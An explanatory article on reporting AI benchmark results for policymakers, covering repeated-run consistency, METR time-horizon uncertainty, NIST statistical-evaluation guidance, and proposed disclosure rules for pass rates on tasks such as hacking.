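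If every answer had an independent 97.8 per cent chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right only 70 per cent of the time. It did much better because nearly all its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong repeatedly. Asking Astra one of those questions again would seldom produce a correct answer, whereas asking Flash-Lite again often would. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from variation between runs.

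The test uses questions that had tripped up a model, so it does not show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. It also does not show that people are more consistent. Individual people were right 91 per cent of the time on the original questions in the final set, but nobody asked them to answer four times.

### One success or every success

Someone could use the Flash-Lite row to argue that the model can solve almost everything in the test, or that it fails four groups out of five. Both claims are correct. Which one an official needs depends on who bears the consequences when the model fails.

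An attacker needs only one success. If a system has an independent 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt at some kind of attack, ten attempts will produce at least one success 89 per cent of the time. A regulator would be wrong to dismiss the system because it "usually fails". Dismissing it could also be a mistake if it always succeeded against a fifth of targets and never against the rest, since an attacker can choose targets. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, makes a similar point about beneficial tasks such as making a scientific breakthrough, where any success rate above zero would be transformative and a higher one would be a bonus.

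A public office needs nearly every case to be right, but a model with a moderate success rate can still be useful if employees can find its mistakes quickly. Suppose an office has 1,000 tasks that each take an employee 25 minutes, or 417 hours in all, and a model gets 80 per cent of them right. If an employee can check a result in 5 minutes, checking everything and redoing the 200 failures takes 167 hours. If checking takes 20 minutes, the total is 417 hours and the model saves no time. Without any checks, 200 people get a wrong decision. The success rate is the same in all three cases, so an official who asks a supplier only for that number will not know whether to buy the product.

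### Reporting a rate with its uncertainty

The margins of error METR publishes with its horizons can be very wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The harder tasks in the November update were meant to address this shortage.

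The interval leaves out some uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats each task's human time as exactly known and ignores failed attempts. Allowing for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An official can therefore trust the trend more than any single figure in hours, although press reports usually lead with the hours.

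In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed such problems in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which recommends explicitly stating the statistical model behind a test result. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST thought common practice relied on unstated assumptions, mixed up different measures of performance and often failed to quantify uncertainty. The report separates an AI model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the test is supposed to represent.

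The two need different margins of error. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a model always gets half of them right and has a 60 per cent chance on each of the others, for an average of 80 per cent. The variance of its score has two parts:

variance = (variance between questions ÷ number of questions) + (variance between runs ÷ total number of answers)

In this example the variance between questions is 0.04 and the average variance between runs is 0.12. Only the variance between runs counts when estimating accuracy on these 200 questions, but both count when estimating accuracy on all similar questions. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

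| Runs of each question | Margin for these 200 questions | Margin for all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 2.8 points |

Running the test 100 times almost removes the effect of chance on the score, but leaves a margin of nearly 3 points for questions that the test does not contain, which only more questions would reduce. A company that reported the half-point margin would be describing its test accurately, but a buyer who applied that margin to the product would be misled. Keller and colleagues show how to separate these sources of variation and estimate each question's difficulty.

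A second NIST document covers how to run automated tests, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026. Princeton University researchers sent the agency their findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Reliability is a pressing issue because, according to research that Kelly and colleagues cite, agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

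The practices in the draft are voluntary, so companies can keep publishing a single percentage. Without setting a pass mark, a legislature could require the summaries that SB 53 already demands to include the number of tasks, the number of runs, the share of tasks the model completed at least once, and the share it completed in every run. A summary might then show that a model completed 30 of 200 hacking tasks at least once in ten runs, and four of those in all ten. A security official would worry about the 30, while a company considering the model for testing its own defences would see that it could rely on the model for only four.
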